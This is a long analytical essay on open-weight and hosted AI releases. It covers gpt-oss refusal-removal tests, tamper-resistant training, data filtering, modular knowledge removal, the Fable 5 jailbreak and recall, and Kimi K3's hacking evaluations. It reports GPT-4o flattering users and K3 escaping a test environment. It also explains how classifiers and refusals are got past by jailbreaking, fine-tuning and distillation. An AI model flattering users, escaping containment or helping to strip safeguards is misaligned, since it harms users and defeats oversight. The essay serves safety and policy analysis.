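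Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. On professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned copy scored three points below o3. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole break-in, every model scored zero without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse made no difference. The browser gave useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures had little to do with security and came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

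OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both areas even after this training, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. They also noted, as Bengio and colleagues did later, that small increases in risk can add up.

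### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers in a one-hour session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. Some of them changed the tests. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated how well models performed, then retested all the models. It also added training material in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory instructions.

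METR explained that the hosted model o3 was already close to the High level and had beaten the expert scores in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory work, which left a narrow margin.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six recommendations METR considered urgent and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders who examine the scores therefore cannot check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

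OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its own account to OpenAI before publishing it. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

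### What people can add to the weights later

A test at release measures what people can do with a model at that time. The weights stay the same afterwards, but people keep improving training methods and the software around them, so the model can become more useful over the years, including to attackers.

OpenAI's own tests show how this happens. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology copy's improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. The browser is added to the software that runs the model, so anyone could attach a better one later. The team also created practice material by having o3 insert mistakes into laboratory instructions. As models improve, they can write better material for training older models.

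The team said it might have gotten more capability out of gpt-oss by collecting more expert data, dividing a task among several copies of the model, combining gpt-oss with other models, or restoring the documents that OpenAI had removed from its training data. The team's practice material for hacking included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI describes the model's hacking scores as probable lower bounds on what it can do.

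The gains may be modest. Wallace and colleagues tried several extra methods in the hacking tests, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code on his own machine could make that many attempts, but on somebody else's live network they would probably get him detected.

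A model's abilities can also grow without bad intent. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could download them and benefit from training he could not have paid for. OpenAI had excluded this possibility from its tests.

The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Better tests of gpt-oss would come too late to change the copies in use. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. New tests of old open-weight models could still warn defenders that attackers may now be able to do things they could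 not do at release.

OpenAI could also argue that gpt-oss was below High because it was no better than o3, which was below High. That argument will not work for the strongest open-weight models now. Zhang points out that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. The developer of such a model would have to show that the model's worst-case version stays below a published threshold, with enough room for several years of better tools. It would also have to attack its own model competently, because a developer with a weaker training system than OpenAI's might fail to bring out dangerous abilities and conclude that the model did not have them.

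### Training a model to resist retraining

Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach the High level. They think safe releases will then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. Researchers had already been working on such methods for several years.

In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training. A program repeatedly retrains the model for a harmful purpose, and the developer adjusts the weights so that this retraining makes little progress while the model keeps its useful abilities. Another approach, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that the model can no longer interpret that text, while trying to leave its activity on harmless text unchanged.

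Researchers measure how durable such protections are by counting the training steps needed to undo them. In each step, the computer shows the model a small batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone existing protections within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. Two teams, one of which included Casper, examined a well-known method based on simulated attacks. Both found that it held up poorly against further training, made the model write less fluently and damaged unrelated abilities.

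Attempts to make a trained model unlearn a subject have done no better. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. This is probably because late training changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights, where a little more training can bring it back.

People can also undo these protections by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models with circuit breaking and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly became ineffective. A company that trained such a model on its own manuals might remove the safeguard without knowing it was there. To protect a large open-weight model, tamper-resistant training would have to survive both this ordinary use and many thousands of training steps by attackers who know how it works and choose their own methods.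 In the checks described here, it survived at most a few hundred steps.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues started earlier, with the text a model learns from. They reasoned that an attacker can easily bring back knowledge that a model is hiding, but has to teach it anything it never learned. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and built a filter with two stages:

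1. *A list of words.* A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
2. *A classifier.* A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether each was about threat-related biology or something harmless, such as a school biology lesson. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

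Few documents reached the second stage, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

The researchers also tested a stricter filter without the classifier. It discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. In the data for the final part of training, this filter removed 9.4% of documents, while the one with the classifier removed 5%.

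The Deep Ignorance researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and saw 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. To measure threat-related knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model could not compare the choices.

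The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and did no better than chance on the version of the test without answer choices to compare. The researchers found no loss from filtering on general tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology. This is encouraging but limited, since the models were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size, and a small loss might matter more in a leading model. Casper and colleagues observe that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A company that wanted its model to help doctors might not accept that.

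### How much hostile training it withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the threat-related documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still had far less of the threat-related knowledge than the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models that relied on safeguards added later. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

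The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material will be harder for an attacker to get. The public question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. An attacker would need experts to collect the real material, and someone with access to those experts might not need the model.

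Kimi K2, one of the largest open-weight models, has about a trillion weights, roughly 150 times as many as the models in this study. Large models can learn from fewer examples, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they therefore need more extensive filtering. Their training data also includes many languages, so a filter that worked well only in English would miss material in the others. To show that filtering protects such a model, its developer would have to train a filtered version at close to full size and attack it with a budget suited to its size. The tests should include realistic laboratory problems as well as multiple-choice questions. This would be expensive, and the developer might discover a weakness in the filter only after months of training.

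### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering does not help when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. They had learned reading and reasoning from the rest of their training text and could apply those skills to a subject they knew nothing about.

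Models with circuit breaking did worse even when given the passage, because the method disrupts how a model processes such text. The researchers therefore combined circuit breaking with filtering, and the combination resisted several attacks better than either method alone. But no model resisted an attacker who first trained it on the threat-related documents and then supplied the passage.

The researchers point out that a person who can find a dangerous paper can read it without a model's help. That objection is fair for a single fact that is easy to look up, but weaker for a novice with ten papers he cannot follow. A capable model could explain them, combine them and work out why his experiment failed. OpenAI's biology copy also improved when it was trained with a browser. A filtered model at today's largest scale would therefore have to pass its tests with a browser and a folder of scientific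 papers, because tests without them would only measure what it remembers.

### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, reusing a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biology. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the cut's effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the hosted model o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing. Both did about equally well on general science, and gpt-oss also did about as well as expected in biology.

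Part of the explanation is probably that half of a very large amount of biology data is still a lot. Textbooks, papers and websites repeat the same facts, so a model that misses one copy may see several others. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their filter flagged, while OpenAI thinned out whole biology datasets. Most of OpenAI's tests also measured ordinary laboratory skill, which a developer would want a model to keep. The comparison concerned the halving, so it is little evidence of what the filter for hazardous material did.

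Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that filtering can work but may depend on the details of how a developer does it. They add that exact comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Wallace and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also say that restoring the removed documents might have made their attack stronger, which would need to be tested on gpt-oss.

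### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

The dangerous parts of virology make up a small share of the world's text, and most chatbot users will never need them. Computer security is different because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. An engineer repairing a missing length check, like the one behind Heartbleed, has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. A filter that removed everything about such flaws would also remove the patches, the bug reports and the manuals that teach programmers to avoid them.

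Hacking also draws on general skills. When gpt-oss failed its security tests, it was usually because it planned badly or mishandled its tools. Developers are trying hard to fix those weaknesses because they also make a model worse at writing software or booking travel. A model that improves at these ordinary tasks will probably get better at hacking, even if its developer never shows it an example.

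O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents, and poorly for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were not reliably harder to turn towards toxic or harmful answers. Filtering out hacking ability would probably be difficult for similar reasons, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. To settle it, a developer would have to show, at the scale of the largest models, that filtering made a model much worse at breaking into systems but left it about as good at writing and repairing code. Neither Deep Ignorance nor the gpt-oss tests attempted this.

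### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, so a hospital laboratory studying a virus would lose the same help as an attacker unless the developer paid to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several filtered models from one training run. The software company AE Studio carried out the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

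One method adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts the next word using its general weights and the virology module together. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

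The researchers first tried this on two million children's stories, then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers. This model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, used as a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the model's general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

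The method worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. A score of 0.60 on a removed subject means that a model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. The modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85, so the modular model had kept less knowledge of those subjects. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject. That could be useful in practice, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

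The evidence on hostile training is much thinner than in Deep Ignorance, because the researchers attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used around 600 times as many. The modular models resisted about as well as filtered ones, but an unlearning method the researchers also tested lost most of its effect. They expect an attacker with substantially more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

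For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing and keep the complete model on its own computers for approved users. Anyone who downloaded the weights could not switch a missing module back on. The developer would have to guard the complete model, because if it leaked, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, anyone could have the modules too. Dario Amodei mentioned this research in Anthropic's July 2026 reply on open weights as one possible way to make them safer.

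Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A cybersecurity module trained on research papers may hold much of what those papers report but leave the programming skill a hacker needs in the general weights.

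Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the subject they had removed. That trend is encouraging, but Kimi K2 is about 200 times larger than their largest model. They also caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A capable model may work out some missing facts from related ones that no filter would remove. An attacker can use whatever the model still knows, however far it trails an ordinary model, so a developer deciding whether to publish a very large model would need to know how much dangerous help it can still give.

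## Claude Fable 5, a hosted model withdrawn and repaired in weeks

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still repair the model after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it from every customer three days later because of a government order, added a new safeguard and brought it back on 1 July. Because Anthropic hosted the model, each change reached all its users at once. But the repair only made misuse less likely, whereas a good software patch removes the flaw. Central control also allowed an official to cut off every user with one letter.

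### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sold the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so the public version needed strong safeguards.

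The most important protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests and answers. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request or answer, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

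Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because this made it less likely that a dangerous one would get through. Its cybersecurity policy was that Fable 5 should never help write malware. The company also blocked professional penetration testing until it had a better way to check who was asking. It wanted to let customers fix known flaws and analyse their logs. It considered searching for flaws that other AI models could already find mostly acceptable, but its classifiers still blocked a large share of those requests.

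Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on a wide range of forbidden tasks. They did not find one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic told customers that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

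### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

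The government had learned that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Reporters who saw the letter differ on how much Lutnick explained. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, from the same newspaper, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited.

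Officials also blamed the company's response. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's reaction to officials' concerns had led to the controls. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

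Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Relations were already bad. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

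The legal basis for the order was doubtful too. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, using a power for the first time, according to an export control expert. Other experts pointed out that the export rules do not cover remote use, which is how customers use a hosted model. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

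Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

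### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour Amazon had reported and pass such requests to Opus 4.8. It did not announce any change to the model itself. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

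The 99% figure comes from the company and applies to one technique. It does not measure how often the classifier would stop a technique that nobody has reported yet.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who asks why her program crashes may get an answer from the weaker model because her question resembles a search for security flaws. Stability AI's strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 caused a similar problem, and many users kept the old model. Fable 5's customers could not do this because the model is hosted.

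Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's safeguards as easily as it had tightened them. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update of 7 August cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help more people understand their laboratory results or symptoms, but it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

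The safeguards on a later version, Fable 5.1, produce 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is partly because Anthropic now lets customers use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. A developer that hosts a model can therefore start with strict safeguards and relax them as it learns more.

### How serious was the bypass?

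Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the developer of the open-weight Kimi K2) found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Anthropic thought the recall was disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak. It predicted that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. However, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

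Kapoor and colleagues had defended open weights in much the same way, by asking what a model adds to what people can already do. The argument works well for the flaws that Fable 5 found. An official could reply that the bypass was worrying because of what else it might unlock. Anthropic answered that it unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked out of caution, and not the model's unusual hacking abilities. On 26 June, Hayum still described the severity as contested. CAISI's later agreement supports Anthropic, but the public knows of it through Anthropic's own account.

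### Scoring a jailbreak

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate software flaws, which helps them decide what to patch first. Anthropic modelled its proposal for jailbreaks on that system, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors would score a jailbreak on four points:

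1. *Capability gain.* How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. *Breadth.* How many different targets and kinds of attack does it work for?
3. *Ease of weaponization.* How much effort and skill does someone who knows the technique need to turn it into a working attack?
4. *Discoverability.* How easily can an attacker find out about the technique?

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Otherwise the assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick remedy, but they can't lower it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass that led to the shutdown would score at or near zero.

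Anthropic illustrates the first point with the Log4j flaw. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

A scale like this could understate the total danger, because the same harmful answer gets a lower score as other models improve, even though it does just as much harm. The developer would also be grading a problem in its own product, which gives it a reason to favour low scores.

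Hayum would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies before judging it. His scale also has four parts: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the method. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from requiring a fix or checking users' identities to cutting off public access. On 12 June it had no such procedure for deciding whether a measure short of a shutdown would be enough.

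### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had repaired a model faster in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly.

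Late on Sunday night, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, much as a software maker rolls back a bad update. That took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

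OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

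OpenAI discovered the scale of the problem by watching how people used the model. It could stop the model from giving more such advice, but could not take back what the model had already given over those few days.

A rollback works when the newest change caused the problem and the old version is acceptable. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5 to restore, because officials worried about the abilities that made the model new. Anthropic had to build a better safeguard instead, which took longer.

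### Why a classifier is weaker than a patch

OpenSSL's repair for Heartbleed discards every message that gives a false length, so nobody needs to estimate how often it works. A classifier, by contrast, learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples. Hayum explains that this boundary is always approximate, and an attacker can search for its errors. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

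If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and the one answer that gets through might be useless. But a patched server blocks the Heartbleed attack no matter how many times someone tries it.

A developer who hosts the model can compensate by noticing the 99 failures and closing the account. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This was a problem for customers with confidential records. Anthropic has since announced a system that would keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, the company lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

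Neither attackers nor defenders have kept the advantage for long. CNAS reports that in January 2026 more than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's defences. In April the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak. It expects people to keep finding new jailbreaks, has invited security researchers to report them, and is setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

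Repairing a hosted model does not affect what people have already taken from it. An attacker can still use code obtained before the fix. A competitor can train its own model on a large number of collected answers, which researchers call distillation, and then publish that model without safeguards. Anthropic has detected large-scale attempts to distill Claude, so Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to detect them.

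### If someone steals the weights

Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5 only because nobody else had the weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals, as people do with open-weight models. A thief would also have the model behind Mythos 5, since both products use the same one. If the weights had been stolen before the order of 12 June, the order would have cut off Anthropic's paying customers but left the stolen copy running.

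A theft would still differ from a public release. The thief might keep the weights private, in which case far fewer people could misuse them. But the thief would probably belong to a government or a skilled criminal group, because leading companies have strong reasons to guard their weights. The developer might not know about the theft. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of the weights probably depends on those companies too.

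Developers can reduce the risk of theft with standard security measures, such as limiting which employees can access the weights and monitoring for large data transfers. If the weights are stolen anyway, the developer cannot update the thief's copy, just as a developer who publishes weights cannot update the copies people download.

### One order for every customer

Fable 5's customers could not opt out of the withdrawal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies could lose service even if they had no foreign users. The law firm advised them to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated process that used the model. Switching to another model could require a new review, because a company might have made promises to its own customers or be subject to industry rules.

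Resilient Cyber reports that the episode led to conversations about open source and AI sovereignty, the idea that a country or company should control the AI it depends on. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need a licence from the US government to keep using it, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

A supplier can also change a hosted model without telling anyone which requests the change affects. On 10 June Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to limit Fable 5's effectiveness for people using it to develop competing models. Users would not be able to see this safeguard, unlike the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. People who run open weights themselves are not exposed to such hidden changes.

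Customers can reduce the risk of depending on one supplier. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout the 19 days, and a company can test a second supplier's model in advance or keep an open-weight one ready, as Hugging Face recommended after its break-in. But a second American supplier would be subject to the same export law, so a company that needs protection against an order like Lutnick's would have to use a supplier outside his authority or run the model itself.

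## Kimi K3, its published weights and the powers left to governments

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July. By the company's own figures in *Kimi K3*, the model scored within about five points of Fable 5 on most benchmarks. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could change or withdraw K3 for every user, as Anthropic had just done with Fable 5. Once they were out, governments could still put pressure on the companies that distribute or run the model, but they could not reach copies that people had downloaded.

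### What the British and American institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested K3's hacking ability while the model was still only a hosted service. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It records how far the model gets towards a working attack on each flaw. At the lowest levels, the model only reaches the faulty code or makes the program crash. At the highest level, arbitrary code execution, the model can run any program on the victim's machine.

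The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and copying out data. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
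|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best models |

The 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got further into the simulated network, but was still far behind the best American models.

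The institutes concluded from the one complete attack that K3 could break into small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A success rate of one in ten might not deter a criminal with many possible victims, because he needs only some attempts to work.

But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. Its builders had put in a route for the attacker to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other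 models.

The gap in the table is also wider than an ordinary attacker would have found. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes switched off the outer safeguards that the public versions have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocked their requests.

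The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done so much worse at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it on Fable 5's answers, as Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused it of doing. Fable 5's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of its answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, the safeguards on a hosted model also limited what a rival could copy into an open-weight one. The test results are consistent with the accusation but do not prove it, since Moonshot may have trained K3 less on security.

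### What Moonshot changed, and when

Moonshot had four days between the institutes' report and its own deadline, and it does not appear to have changed the model in that time. Moonshot published the full weights on Hugging Face (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The model card lists dozens of benchmark scores but describes no safeguards or tests for misuse. When the institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, they kept the finding about K3's safeguards.

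A quick fix would have helped little, because anyone with the weights can bypass filters and train away refusals. To limit what others could do with K3, Moonshot would have had to delay publication or train the model differently from the start.

In October 2026 Moonshot introduced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

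Deep Ignorance did not test filtering out hacking knowledge, and Moonshot's result suggests this is as hard as the paper's researchers feared. Filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. An attacker can also train the published model on the missing material, and the comparison of the two versions does not measure how much ability that would restore.

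Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. That is a fairly weak promise, because the comparison is with the strongest models anywhere, including hosted ones with safeguards, so K3.1 Pro could be second best in the world at hacking and still meet it.

Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, went further and withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

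None of this affects K3, which anyone can still download in its original form. There is little public evidence about how people have misused it. In August Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a closed test environment, though the model did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The clearest recent case of criminal use involves another open-weight model. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Criminals who run K3 on their own machines leave no record with Moonshot, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

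### Too large for most people to run

Stable Diffusion 1.5 could run on a gaming graphics card. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Moonshot stores them at about four bits each, which makes the file roughly 1.4 terabytes.

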